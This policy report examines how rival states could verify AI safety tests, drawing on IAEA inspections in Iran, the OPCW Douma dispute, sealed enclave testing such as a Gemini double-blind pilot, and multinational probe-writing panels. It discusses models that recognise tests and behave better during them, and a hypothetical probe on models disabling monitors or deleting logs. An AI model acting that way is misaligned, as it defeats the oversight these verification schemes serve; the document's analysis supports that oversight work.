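The United States, Britain, France and Germany backed all four resolutions. Russia and China opposed all four, joined by Burkina Faso the first time and Niger after that. After the September vote, Iran's ambassador in Vienna, Reza Najafi, called the resolution a "political tool" that had ruined confidence in the agency's independence. By then the United States, one of the sponsors, was at war with Iran again, having launched new strikes with Israel on 28 February 2026. But the voting pattern doesn't show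 whether the finding was fair, because Iran's friends would probably have voted the same way even if the accusation were entirely true.

Israel had also influenced where the agency looked. In 2018 its prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said publicly that a warehouse at Turquzabad, near Tehran, was a secret nuclear store. Inspectors took their own samples there the following year and found uranium particles, so the source of the tip doesn't make the result false. But nobody could prompt a similar inspection of Israel, because it has never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

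Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, complained that the attackers had disrupted the inspections and then used the disruption as a pretext for the September resolution. Najafi made much the same argument in November, saying that blaming Iran reversed cause and effect, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), by the Iranian state broadcaster PressTV. The complaint is reasonable for the inspections that stopped in June 2025, but weaker as an answer to the September resolution, which concerned uranium traces that Iran had failed to explain for years before the war.

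The agency replies that Iran's duties continue. Grossi told the Security Council in October 2026 that access was "Iran's legal obligation", according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) describes a confidential report from November in which the agency offered to return at short notice and suggested "technical and gradual measures". Iran refused to discuss this while it was under threat of further attacks. Iran also stressed the need for confidentiality, because the United States had offered up to $20 million for information on the Iranian nuclear programme. Iran's letter, as the Associated Press describes it, contains no evidence that inspectors had leaked anything.

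In this case nobody has shown the kind of misuse that the United States admitted at UNSCOM, and the charge of bias remains unproven. The agency has still lost access and information. Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that Iran had not let inspectors into the bombed sites by 19 November 2026. The agency cannot say what has happened to 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent, which it would normally verify every month.

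### The leaked documents on Douma

On 7 April 2018 an attack killed dozens of people in Douma, a rebel-held town near Damascus. The United States, Britain and France blamed the Syrian government and fired missiles at suspected chemical weapons sites a week later. The OPCW's fact-finding mission did not reach the scene until two weeks after the attack, according to a briefing by its Director-General, Fernando Arias, in Al-Bab (2019). In March 2019 the mission reported "reasonable grounds" to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical as a weapon, probably chlorine gas, but its mandate did not allow it to say who was responsible.

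Two former employees disagreed. Ian Henderson had studied two gas cylinders found at the scene and thought someone had more probably placed them there by hand than dropped them from an aircraft, which would suggest that rebels had staged the attack. His paper appeared online in May 2019. Brendan Whelan, a chemist who had written much of the first draft of the mission's report, objected that the final version left out the opinion of German toxicologists. Whelan (2026) says they had ruled out chlorine as the cause of more than 40 deaths.

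Whelan also alleges a conflict of interest. When he asked to see Arias, he had to go through the chief of cabinet, who had been France's representative at the OPCW when France joined the missile strikes. Moscow used the leaks to support its claim that the attack was staged as a pretext for Western military action, according to Business Recorder's *Chemical warfare watchdog defends Syria report*.

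The OPCW stood by its conclusion. SABC News reported that Arias said the mission had left out Henderson's paper because it pointed to who was responsible, which was outside the mission's remit. The OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020) adds that Henderson had played a minor supporting role and had not seen all the evidence. Whelan had approved the interim report in writing and left before the mission did most of its analysis. Three outside experts, in engineering, ballistics and metallurgy, had advised the mission. The investigators accused Henderson and Whelan of serious breaches of confidentiality, but could not show that either had given Henderson's paper to the website that published it.

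In January 2023, after a two-year investigation, a separate OPCW team with the power to name culprits reported that at least one Syrian air force helicopter had dropped the two cylinders, killing 43 people whom the team identified by name. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Chemical Weapons Watchdog Blames Syrian Air Force for Douma Attack* reports that the team used 70 samples and 66 witness interviews. According to OPCW (2023), the team built on the earlier mission's conclusions and also made its own inquiries. Both teams worked for the same organisation under the same Director-General, so a determined sceptic won't accept the second as an independent check on the first.

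Whelan later won a case against the OPCW at the ILO tribunal, which set aside the penalties against him and awarded him 20,000 euros because the OPCW had not given him a fair hearing. The tribunal did not decide what happened in Douma. Al-Bab's *Deniers of chemical attacks in Syria claim employment tribunal's ruling proves them* (2026), which is scathing about the dissenters, and Almassian, a commentator who sides with them, agree on both points. ScheerPost (2026), which is also sympathetic to Whelan, quotes a submission in which the OPCW stated that its published report did not include the toxicologists' information.

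The evidence on what happened in Douma favours the OPCW, which had far more of it than either dissenter had seen. Its treatment of dissent is harder to defend. The 2019 report did not mention that some toxicologists had doubted chlorine as the cause of death, or explain why the mission had not been persuaded. When Whelan wrote to two former colleagues about the omission, the chief of cabinet told them that Arias's instructions were "to not engage with this person".

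### Safeguards for a probe custodian

| Safeguard | Failure it would have prevented or limited | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The custodian employs and pays its own staff | American technicians working inside UNSCOM for Washington | A recruit may secretly be a spy |
| It buys and inspects its own computers and software | The antennas hidden in UNSCOM's equipment | It may lack engineers good enough to find a hidden device |
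| Members pay assessed contributions, and it keeps a reserve | UNSCOM's dependence on what governments chose to lend | A large member may stop paying for years |
| One office receives intelligence and sends none back | UNSCOM's recordings going to three governments | Accurate tips can still steer the tests |
| Removing the director takes two-thirds of all members | Bustani's dismissal by 48 states | Members can threaten not to renew a contract |
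| Staff publish every result in a fixed form by a fixed date | The months in which CAISI's DeepSeek-R1 results went unpublished | Governments can plan around the date |
| Each report includes any dissent and a reply to it | The charge that the OPCW suppressed evidence on Douma | Opponents may quote the dissent without the reply |

As inspectors arrived in Baghdad in 2002, Blix admitted that even with his reforms he could not rule out spies on his team, and said he would dismiss any he found, according to a Reuters report quoted by the Institute for Public Accuracy. A spy at a custodian would be worse in one respect, because copying its probe bank might take only minutes.

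The rule against sending intelligence back would matter even more for AI than it did in Iraq. A thorough test of state B's model produces a list of requests that get past its safeguards. If banks and ministries in state B use the model, that list is a set of working attacks on them, and state A's intelligence service would badly want it. The custodian would have to withhold the list from every other member. It could warn the developer, but a description precise enough to help fix the model would also reveal something about the probes.

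Accurate tips need a different remedy. The custodian could log each tip, report the routine results separately from those of any extra test prompted by a tip, and run the same extra test on models from other states. In the earlier example, the public would see 4 failures in 100 on the routine test, 20 in 100 on the extra test, and the score of state A's own models in the same area.

If a member that paid 22 per cent of the budget left, a reserve equal to one year's budget would cover the gap for about four and a half years. The custodian could also imitate UNMOVIC's funding by charging a small compulsory fee to every developer whose models it tests. A fee set by treaty would not give developers ownership of the probes, whereas OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath gave it ownership of the questions. A developer unhappy with its score also could not stop paying the fee. The custodian would still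 depend on governments to collect the fee, and they could stop doing so.

A powerful member may share less with a custodian it has less influence over. In *Weaknesses of UNMOVIC*, a slide from the period, the US Department of Defense complained that the new body's structure reduced American influence and left only one American among its top leaders. The department conceded that this would make UNMOVIC more acceptable abroad, but predicted that UNMOVIC would be less effective and that Washington might share less intelligence with it. An American government that felt the same about a probe custodian would keep its best probes at home, which would weaken the bank. But Beijing would probably reject any test run by a custodian full of American officials.

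The custodian may also struggle to hire salaried staff, since no international body can match what AI companies pay. It might have to accept some seconded engineers. It could let them build software and work on public probes but deny them access to the secret bank and the tested models' responses.

Publishing dissent is awkward when the evidence is secret, but a dissenting note can give numbers without quoting any probe. For example, two of nine reviewers might write that 12 of a model's 20 failures came from probes that did not belong in a safety test. The other seven would answer in the same document, which would also state how much of the evidence each side had seen. Staff would need a way to file such notes without going through the director's office, and the tested state would need a separate procedure for its complaints.

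Such a note in the 2019 report would have left Whelan with less to reveal. Russia might well have quoted it and ignored the reply, but other governments could have read both.

The custodian should also announce in advance that it uses control probes, without identifying them. In April 2018, after the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter were poisoned in England, Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, read from a confidential laboratory report prepared for the OPCW. The report mentioned traces of BZ, an incapacitating chemical, and Lavrov suggested that BZ, not a Novichok nerve agent, had poisoned the Skripals. According to Al-Bab, the OPCW explained days later that the BZ came from a control sample. A leaked list of failed probes could mislead people in the same way if it included answers the custodian had planted.

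### When a government uses a true result

No staffing or funding arrangement would have stopped Israel from attacking Iran the day after the board's vote. In 2018, Western missiles hit Syria before the OPCW's investigators reached Douma. In Iraq, UNMOVIC inspected for nearly four months without finding stockpiles of banned weapons. Though independent, it had no power over the American and British decision to invade in March 2003. American searchers found no stockpiles afterwards either.

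A custodian can at least make its results harder to misquote. Grossi's statement that his agency had no proof of a bomb programme reached most people after the bombing had started. A test report could include that kind of caveat from the outset. If a model failed 20 per cent of a set of hacking probes, for example, the report could state that this does not show whether the developer meant the model for attacks, and give the failure rates of comparable models from other countries.

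The founding agreement could also set the consequences of a test result before anyone knows the result. Members might agree that a failure rate above 5 per cent leads to a second test and 60 days for repairs before any restrictions on trade. A government could still ban the model on the first day, but it would be breaking the agreement, and other states could see that the test result did not require the ban.

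The tested state may stop cooperating after a ban like that, even if it accepts that the result was true. The custodian could still test open-weight models but would lose access to closed ones, and its last results for those would become more outdated with each new version.

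## Running a secret test inside sealed computers

A custodian that pays its own staff and buys its own machines may still hire a spy. Sealed computing partly addresses this risk by running the probes on the model inside protected hardware that neither the custodian's staff nor the developer can look into, so the two states need to trust fewer people. The method matters most for closed models, since a custodian can test open-weight models on its own machines.

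### Secrets on both sides

An outside tester usually reaches a closed model through the developer's own online service, so the developer could record every test input. Some developers promise certain customers that they will keep no data. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) found it unclear whether outside testers get this promise, or could check that a developer kept it. The paper cites the risk of recording as the reason OpenAI's o3 model was tested only on the semi-private version of the ARC Prize Foundation's test, not the fully private one.

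They call this a mutual privacy problem, in which each party needs something the other wants to hide. The tester needs to know which version of the model it is testing, and may want one without safeguards to find the limits of what the model can do. The developer wants to protect its weights and training methods, and to be sure the tester stays within agreed limits. The easiest way to check that is to watch the test, but watching exposes the tester's probes.

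Secrecy has drawbacks, which Bucknall and colleagues acknowledge. The public cannot easily judge a test it cannot see, so they suggest that an accreditation body could vouch for the testers, as the OPCW does for its designated laboratories. Secrecy also prevents the developer from helping the testers. Anthropic said after one outside test that it could have helped the testers find more worrying behaviour if it had known more about their approach. Losing this help matters between friendly organisations, but few governments would want a rival's company to help with the test anyway.

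### A sealed run, step by step

Sealed computing relies on secure enclaves, which are protected areas of a computer that encrypt everything in their memory. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a signing key from them. The manufacturer publishes certificates that let anyone check that a signature came from a genuine chip.

Suppose state B's developer and the custodian agree on a test. One of them rents a machine with an enclave and starts the agreed program. As each layer of software loads, the machine calculates its hash, a short code that changes completely if anyone alters the software. The chip then signs a report of the hashes, called an attestation. The developer and the custodian each check the signature and compare the hashes with those they expect. Each also sends a fresh random number that the chip must include in the report, so nobody can reuse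 an old report from a machine that ran the agreed software.

A hash is useful only to someone who knows which software produces it. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends software that anyone can build from public source code into a bit-for-bit identical file. State B's engineers could read the code, build it, and compute for themselves the hash the chip should report.

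Neither side sends its secrets before this point. The developer then encrypts the model and the custodian encrypts the probes so that only this enclave can decrypt them. The program runs the probes on the model, scores the answers and releases the agreed results. The enclave then shuts down, which erases its memory. If the only output is the number of failures out of 100, it carries less than seven bits of information, about as much as a single letter, which is too little to smuggle out a model or a probe.

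Both sides may also want to hide some of their code, since the software that runs a model contains trade secrets. In Trask and colleagues' scheme, each side can black out parts of its code as long as those parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave.

The scheme still requires some trust. According to Trask and colleagues, the company that runs the machine and the company that made the chip could break the seal if they worked together.

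### Commitments and shared keys

An attestation proves which program ran, but state B also wants to know that nobody changed the probes after seeing the model. The custodian can prove this with a commitment, which means publishing a hash of the probe bank before the test. With a standard method such as SHA-256, the hash is 64 characters long however large the bank is, and nobody can work back from it to the probes. Before hashing, the custodian should add a long random number to each probe. Otherwise, state B could guess short or formulaic probes, hash its guesses and look for a match.

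The custodian can hash each probe with its scoring rule, hash those hashes in pairs, and repeat until one hash is left. It can then prove that one probe was in the bank without revealing the others, which a single hash of the whole file would not allow. To prove that a retired probe came from a bank of 1,000, the custodian publishes that probe, its random number and ten other hashes. Some probes, such as those containing weapons knowledge, can never be published. For these, the enclave can check the loaded probes against the published hash and include the result in its attestation.

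Commitments also let the states draw probes fairly. Each state publishes the hash of a secret random number, and once both hashes are public, both states reveal their numbers. The program combines the numbers to pick 100 probes from the bank. Neither state can steer the draw, because each fixed its number before seeing the other's. A state could still refuse to reveal its number, so the rules would have to treat that as refusing the test.

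A dishonest custodian might commit to several banks and later reveal whichever suited it. If the rules permitted only one bank per test, a public log that accepts new entries but allows no deletions would expose this. If the log also recorded the start of every run, outsiders could see when a result had not been published, which would make selective publication harder.

The bank is encrypted between tests, and someone has to hold the key. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to split a key so that, for example, any three of five holders can rebuild it but any two learn nothing about it. Each holder gets a different point on a parabola, and the key is the height at which the curve crosses the vertical axis. Three holders can work out the curve from their points, but infinitely many parabolas pass through any two points. ICANN, which coordinates the internet's system of names,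 protects a backup of its most important key this way. Seven people from different countries hold the shares, and any five can restore the key.

With a three-of-five rule, the custodian can still open the bank if two holders refuse to cooperate or lose their shares, and two dishonest holders can't open it alone. Suppose the United States, China, Singapore and two American allies hold one share each. The United States and its allies can then open the bank without telling China. The mathematics doesn't help with choosing the holders, and it can't stop someone from copying the bank once it is open. The holders should therefore send their shares only to an enclave whose attestation they have checked, never to a person.

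### Gemini in an enclave

In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), Google DeepMind announced on 27 August 2026 that outside testers had run probes on one of its closed models without seeing the model's weights or revealing the probes to Google. Trask and colleagues, who include staff from Google and the testing organisations, give the technical details.

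The test used Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small model that Google had previewed in June 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (Jun 2025)*. The model ran on a rented Google Cloud machine with an Intel processor and one Nvidia H100, a chip for running AI models. Google streamed the weights into the enclave. PySyft, software from the American non-profit OpenMined, collected each side's code and material and ran the test once both sides had approved it.

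Two organisations tested the model in turn, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) went first, using probes from AILuminate, a safety benchmark by the industry consortium MLCommons. The probes covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime, and came from a reserve that no model had ever processed. Outside suppliers had written them under non-disclosure agreements, and MLCommons did not share them widely even with the working groups that had defined the hazards. Singapore's AI safety institute then used its own private set of probes to try to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore.

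Trask and colleagues don't report the model's safety scores, the number of probes or the cost of a run. They cite Nvidia's figure that the enclave slows computing by less than 5 per cent, but did not measure this. The pilot is therefore evidence that such a test can run, but not of how safe Gemini is. It is still useful for a treaty, because a government institute ran secret probes on another country's closed model without showing them to the developer.

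The model's individual answers left the enclave, and AVERI's staff decrypted them and scored them by hand. This avoids relying on an automatic scorer, but it gives the tester a list of requests that got past the model's safeguards. A custodian would have to keep that list from its members.

Google also had more control than a rival state would accept. Its engineers could not rebuild the model's software entirely from open-source parts, so AVERI agreed to go ahead without being able to inspect all the code. Outsiders can read the source code of the enclave's operating system, but they cannot build an identical copy to check its hash, because each build includes a private signing key. Google's own services signed and verified the attestation. The warning about collusion is more serious because Google developed the model, owned the machine and took part in the checking. The set-up protects well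 against accidental training on the probes, but less well against a company determined to steal them.

A Chinese official would also notice that the model, the cloud, the chip designs and the non-profit were all American, and that Google was among OpenMined's early funders. NIST, which includes CAISI, also collaborates with OpenMined on evaluations that protect both sides' secrets. None of this suggests a hidden flaw, and anyone can read PySyft's code, but Beijing would want its own engineers to read it.

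Model size is another limit. The H100 in the pilot had 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would need at least 13 such chips just to hold the parameters. Trask and colleagues plan to link many enclaves with encrypted connections, but the timing of messages between chips might then reveal something about the model. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues had already raised that concern in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, after a pilot in 2024.

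The 2024 pilot involved OpenMined, Anthropic and the British institute, and used only public material: the old open model GPT-2 and five rows of biology data. It took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on the same call. The transfer and computing took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, and people spent the rest writing, reviewing and approving the code. In the 2026 pilot, too, legal agreements and code review took more effort than the computing. Between rival governments, whose security agencies would want to read every line, the agreements and review could take months.

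### What Attestable Audits measured

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) reports the measurements that the Gemini pilot lacks, though for a much smaller system. Its design has three stages. First, an enclave can compress the model and attest that the smaller version came from the original. A second enclave then runs the test and posts the result to a public log, together with the hashes of the model, the test code and the probes. Finally, users talk to the model inside an enclave that checks the model's hash against the log.

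The researchers, all at Cambridge, tested a compressed version of Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on Amazon's enclaves. These did not support graphics chips (GPUs), which normally run AI models. The researchers used 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, covering general knowledge, summarising and toxic content. For comparison, they ran the compressed model without an enclave and the uncompressed one on a GPU.

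| Set-up | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second | Correct on general knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 processor cores | $5.80 | 1.84 | 51.4% |
| No enclave, 4 cores | $2.61 | 2.04 | 52.6% |
| No enclave, 8 cores | $3.01 | 3.54 | 48.6% |
| GPU, no enclave, uncompressed model | $0.12 | 202 | 58.9% |

The enclave itself caused little of the slowdown, most of which came from running without a GPU. The enclave roughly doubled the price because it needed a larger machine. The paper's introduction gives the cost as 21.7 times that of a GPU, but that ratio is for the ordinary four-core machine. At the prices in the table, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as a GPU.

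This overhead hardly matters for a short test. If a model writes 500 tokens in answer to each of 100 probes, the test takes about seven and a half hours and costs $2.90. But it would take almost 16 days to write 2.5 million tokens, the limit the institutes set for one hacking attempt in their third joint exercise. Schnabl and colleagues expected that enclaves with GPUs could cut the overhead to about five times, and the Gemini pilot has since used such an enclave.

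The accuracy figures matter more for a treaty. The compressed model scored 7.5 points lower than the full model on general knowledge, partly because of the compression and partly because of a different set-up. An attestation can prove that someone compressed the right model in the agreed way, but not that the compressed model is as dangerous as the full one. A verifying state should therefore insist on testing the full model.

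### The model that people actually use

State B could submit a cautious version of its model and sell a different version. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with Volkswagen, whose cars contained software that detected official emissions tests from signs such as the position of the steering wheel and cut emissions only during them. An AI developer would not need software to detect the test, because the developer itself loads the model into the enclave.

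The third stage of Attestable Audits would let users detect a simple swap of one model for another. If the public service also runs in enclaves, a user's computer can check that the model's hash matches the one in the test log. Companies have begun to build services like this. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes one from Microsoft that lets customers verify the approved versions of the model, the software that runs it and its standing instructions. Such checks would protect customers who use the official service and check the attestation. They would not reveal a second copy running in a military data centre, and a copy with the correct hash can still behave differently when its standing instructions change.

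A custodian could make a cruder check without the developer's help. It could buy access to the public service under another name, send it a few thousand harmless questions, and compare the answers with the sealed model's. A large difference would need explaining, but a small one might go unnoticed. The check also would not catch a model that recognises tests and behaves better during them, because the tested and public versions would be the same.

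*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes devices that could prove that a developer ran agreed tests at regular intervals during training. This would make a last-minute substitution harder, but the developer would have to install the devices before training starts.

### Errors that a seal can hide

An attestation does not show that the probes were fair. Someone still has to review their content before the custodian commits to them.

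The seal can make honest mistakes harder to find. The Japanese institute that tested GLM-5.3 found its faulty set-up by reading logs. An enclave that released only the final score would have kept those logs secret and attested the wrong score. To catch such mistakes, the custodian could add simple control probes and let the enclave also release the number of tool calls, errors and unfinished answers, which would reveal little about the probes. To find subtler mistakes, a person would have to read the transcripts, and the states would have to agree on who.

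### Hardware that both rivals can trust

The hardest part for rival states is trusting the chip. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that the chip had any. The US government would be at least as suspicious of an enclave on a Chinese chip.

A state that hosts the machine could also attack its hardware. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and elsewhere published an attack called TEE.fail. They placed a device costing less than $1,000 between a server's processor and its memory, extracted the key that an Intel chip uses for attestation, and used it to forge reports. A host state could certainly afford the same equipment. The attack casts doubt on Trask and colleagues' claim that physically inspecting the memory would not reveal its contents.

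The two states could run the test on an American chip and again on a Chinese one, and accept the result only if the scores agree within normal random variation. Schnabl and colleagues point out that when a test uses several kinds of enclave, someone would have to break all of them to fake a result, but only one to leak the model or the probes.

Nuclear arms control has dealt with this problem for longer. An inspector wants to confirm that a closed container holds weapons plutonium, but a full measurement would reveal the warhead's design. From 1996 to 2002 the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on detectors with an "information barrier", which keeps the measurements inside and shows only a green or red light. A Russian weapons laboratory later built a prototype with American support and demonstrated it in 2009. From 2007 Britain and Norway developed their own barrier. Engineers from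 both countries agreed on the design and built it together, so neither country had to trust a device that the other had made.

Joint design reduces the risk of a flaw in every machine, but one side might still tamper with a few of them. To guard against this, the states can build more machines than the inspection needs and pick at random. Suppose they build 20 identical machines, pick one for the test and take ten others apart. If state B has secretly altered one machine, there is a 5 per cent chance that the test uses it and a 50 per cent chance that inspectors dismantle it. Altering more machines doesn't help, because with three altered, the chance that the test uses one and the inspectors find none falls to about 3 per cent. The inspectors must choose before the test, because neither side can safely take home a machine that has held secrets.

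These odds assume that inspectors would recognise an altered machine. That is plausible for a simple radiation detector. The researchers Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser built one around a 1970s processor of the kind used in the Apple II, because its makers could hardly have planned to sabotage a future warhead inspection. That processor has a few thousand transistors, whereas an H100 has 80 billion, too many for anyone to check them all.

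A more realistic plan might be to leave the AI chip unchecked and jointly build the simple parts around it. The machine would sit in a guarded room without a network connection, and all its output would go through a small device that passes only an agreed number of digits. A backdoor in the chip would have great difficulty sending out the model or the probes, but it could still falsify the score, which is a reason to repeat the test on the other country's chip. Afterwards, staff from both states could watch each other destroy the memory.

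In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues propose a broader system, with special-purpose verification hardware in ordinary data centres and a separate data centre that both sides have verified and that can run computations on their secrets. They judge that states cannot yet verify compliance with rules about what data centres compute, but could after about five years of serious effort. The shared data centre would also need a site, and the United States may be reluctant to send even encrypted weights abroad.

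## Writing the tests through multinational panels

Even with sealed hardware, the fairness of the tests depends on the panel that writes and approves them. No rival governments have set up such a panel for AI, so this section draws mostly on school tests, a mathematics contest and some arithmetic.

### How a test can favour its authors' country

A test can favour one country without anybody intending it, because people write questions about what they know. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in subjects such as law and medicine, is among the most widely used tests of AI models. *Global MMLU* (2024) found that 28 per cent of its questions require culturally sensitive knowledge, and that most of those requiring geographical knowledge concern North America or Europe. Translating the exam doesn't remove the bias. The models ranked differently on the culturally sensitive questions than on the rest.

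Chinese researchers have complained about this for years. C-Eval is a Chinese benchmark built largely from mock school and university exams. Its creators objected to the "geographical biases towards the domestic knowledge of the regions that produce them" in English-language benchmarks, according to China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media. In *McBE*, Lan, Su and colleagues (2025) made a similar complaint about tests for social prejudice and wrote 4,077 test items based on Chinese language and culture. The newsletter Lingua Sinica reports that DeepSeek's developers filtered "contentious content" out of the training data for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V2, to reduce regional bias. The developers said the model therefore scored poorly on a morality benchmark "mainly associated with American values".

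These complaints matter less for hacking probes, which have clear results whoever writes them, than for probes about disinformation or privacy.

Chinese authors have their own biases. One C-Eval question asks for the only source of Hong Kong's high degree of autonomy, and the answer marked correct is authorisation by the central government. But slanted questions don't always favour models from the same country, because a model can learn the expected answers wherever its developer is based. China Media Project notes that ChatGPT outscored a model from Tsinghua University and the Chinese company Zhipu AI on C-Eval's questions about Communist Party ideology.

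*Xiezhi* (2023), another Chinese benchmark, acknowledged its Chinese bias and tried to reduce it by deleting questions involving political stances, balancing Chinese and English names, and adding words such as "In China" to questions that relied on common Chinese values. A panel could similarly name the country whose law applies in a probe about copyright or privacy.

### From a treaty clause to a probe

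Suppose a treaty requires each member to ensure that its models do not disable the systems that monitor them. The panel first has to define "disable". A model might switch the monitor off, delete its logs or move its work to a machine that the monitor doesn't cover. It might also pause the monitor because an administrator told it to, or try to switch it off and fail. If the panel doesn't decide which of these count, each author group will decide for itself, and their differences will later cause disputes about scores.

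Each author group then drafts its own probes, so that the model's results on each group's probes can be compared later. A draft should include the scoring rule, the part of the definition the probe tests, and two sample responses, one that passes and one that fails.

Members of another group review each draft without knowing who wrote it. Before reading the scoring rule, they should write down what a careful model would do. If that behaviour would fail under the rule, either the rule is wrong or the probe's wording is unclear.

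Next, the panel pilots the drafts on open-weight models from several countries, using offline computers. A pilot should catch mechanical faults like the wrong file name that spoiled one of the institutes' hacking tasks in 2025. Scorers from two groups mark the same responses, so the panel can see where the groups interpret a rule differently. Exam writers usually drop questions that everyone answers correctly, but the panel should keep a probe that every model passes if it covers a serious hazard, because the next model may fail it.

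The panel then votes on each probe. Under simple majority voting, one rival could be outvoted every time, while a unanimity rule would give every group a veto. A compromise would require approval from two groups other than the one that wrote the probe, with at least one from outside its alliance. If half the drafts are approved, a panel that wants 300 probes has to write 600.

Approved probes go to the custodian, which retires each one after an agreed number of uses, or earlier if it may have leaked. Retired probes that contain nothing dangerous can be published, so outsiders can judge the panel's past work.

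### Who should write which probes

*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, University of Oxford, 2025) compares four kinds of test writer: government institutes, institutes working with hired experts, third parties with outside funding, and the AI companies themselves. It suggests that governments first ask who is capable of writing a test, which depends on expertise, security clearance, access to the model and money, and then look for speed and independence among the capable candidates. If the best candidate has a conflict of interest, the paper suggests asking whether a public body could tell that the test was bad.

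In their examples, government institutes should write the tests of whether a model gives detailed instructions for advanced biological weapons, because the tests may draw on classified information. For hacking, and for help with biological weapons that uses only unclassified information, they recommend that governments fund several third parties to write tests and perhaps also require companies to write them.

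One of the paper's 15 authors, Yi Zeng, directs the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, but the paper is about authors within one country and mentions international work only briefly. Independence means something different between rivals, because the verifying state's institute has no financial stake in the tested company, but its government may want the company to fail. The table applies the paper's approach to a test between rivals, and its entries are inferences.

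| Author | Likely bias | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|
| Verifying state's institute | Too harsh | Weapons knowledge it cannot share |
| Tested company | Too lenient | Weaknesses specific to its own model |
| Funded third party | Towards its funder's interests | Unclassified biology and hacking |
| Multinational panel | Towards whatever no member objects to | Behaviour that states can define together |

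Rivals would also have to consider what they give away by working together. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI testing is a harder area for cooperation than research on verification or shared safety protocols, but that writing test questions together carries limited risk. The danger is greater when rivals share techniques for getting the best performance out of a model, since these can also improve the model. Telling models to "think step by step", for example, raised their scores on many tasks, and some developers later built the instruction into their products. Joint test runs may require access to each other's systems, and a precise measure of a dangerous ability can guide someone trying to build a model with that ability.

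A cautious panel would write probes and scoring rules together without sharing advanced testing techniques. The participating groups would still need to agree on some basic instructions for the model, since differences in instructions alone changed scores by several points in the institutes' first joint exercise. National authors would probably still write the probes on the most dangerous subjects, so the panel could have difficulty checking the probes that matter most.

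### How the Mathematical Olympiad chooses its problems

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) has let rival countries write each other's exam since 1959. Each country sends up to six school students and a leader, usually a mathematician. Under the IMO's *Regulations* (2025), every country except the host may submit up to six new problems in secret. The host appoints a committee to make a shortlist, and the leaders choose six problems from it by majority vote, with one vote each. In 2010 the chosen problems came from France, Hong Kong, the United States, Poland, the Netherlands and Iran, so the American and Iranian teams each had to solve a problem from the other's country.

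The leaders know the problems before their students sit the exam, so the organisers keep them apart. At the 2026 contest in Shanghai, the leaders were due to receive the shortlist on 10 July, three days before the students arrived and five days before the first exam. The rules barred the leaders from contacting their students, or the deputy leaders who looked after the students, from the leaders' arrival until the end of the second exam on 16 July. The shortlist stays confidential until the end of the following year's contest.

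This system appears to have failed in 2010. Kreussler (2010), in *Ireland's Participation in the 51st International Mathematical Olympiad*, reports that the leaders first met near Almaty, about 950 kilometres from the host city, Astana. They received the official solutions several days before the first exam. After the second exam, they held an extraordinary meeting and disqualified North Korea. Britain's leader, Smith (2010), wrote in *International Mathematical Olympiad 2010* that some North Korean students had allegedly given solutions "exceptionally close" to the official ones. Neither Smith nor Kreussler explains how the solutions could have reached the students, and the case remains controversial. The Olympiad had also disqualified North Korea in 1991.

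Smith worried almost as much about how suspicion affected everyone else. Many leaders believed, rightly or wrongly, that some countries cheated systematically. One leader told him that he always asked for one mark more than his students' work deserved because everyone else did. Deputies also broke the isolation for an innocent reason. They could not reach their students and were concerned about their living conditions, so they began texting the leaders during the first exam. A panel that isolates its reviewers too harshly could also give them good reasons to break the rules.

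Smith wanted only a few trusted experts to see the exam in advance. Fifteen years later, every leader who attended still received the shortlist under the rules. But the organisers withhold it from people they can't isolate. When the pandemic moved the 2020 contest online, the jury chair approved the problems on the leaders' behalf, with advice from the board (IMO, 2020). Under the 2026 rules, any country that takes part remotely does not receive the shortlist.

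A leak is less of a threat to a single AI test than to the Olympiad. A student can memorise a leaked solution overnight, but a developer can hand over a frozen model and publish a commitment to its file before anyone from the tested state reads the probes. A leak after that cannot help the model pass the current test. However, the Olympiad needs its problems only once, while a custodian may want to reuse the same probes for years, and nobody can isolate reviewers for that long.

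### How PISA reviews its questions

PISA, the OECD's test of 15-year-olds, has to be fair to students in dozens of countries. The United States takes part, as did four Chinese regions in 2018. According to the OECD's *The development and implementation of PISA*, a board on which each participating country is represented sets the priorities, and international expert groups check that the material suits different cultures and school systems. Contractors develop the test. Governments therefore have a say in what PISA measures without negotiating every sentence of the test.

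Countries can also submit questions, and national centres review the drafts for errors and cultural problems. Students in the participating countries then take a field trial, usually a year before the main test. They answer many more questions than PISA needs, and the organisers drop those that work badly. The OECD's *PISA 2025 Technical Standards* (2025) states that the aim is for results to reflect students' performance rather than unrelated factors.

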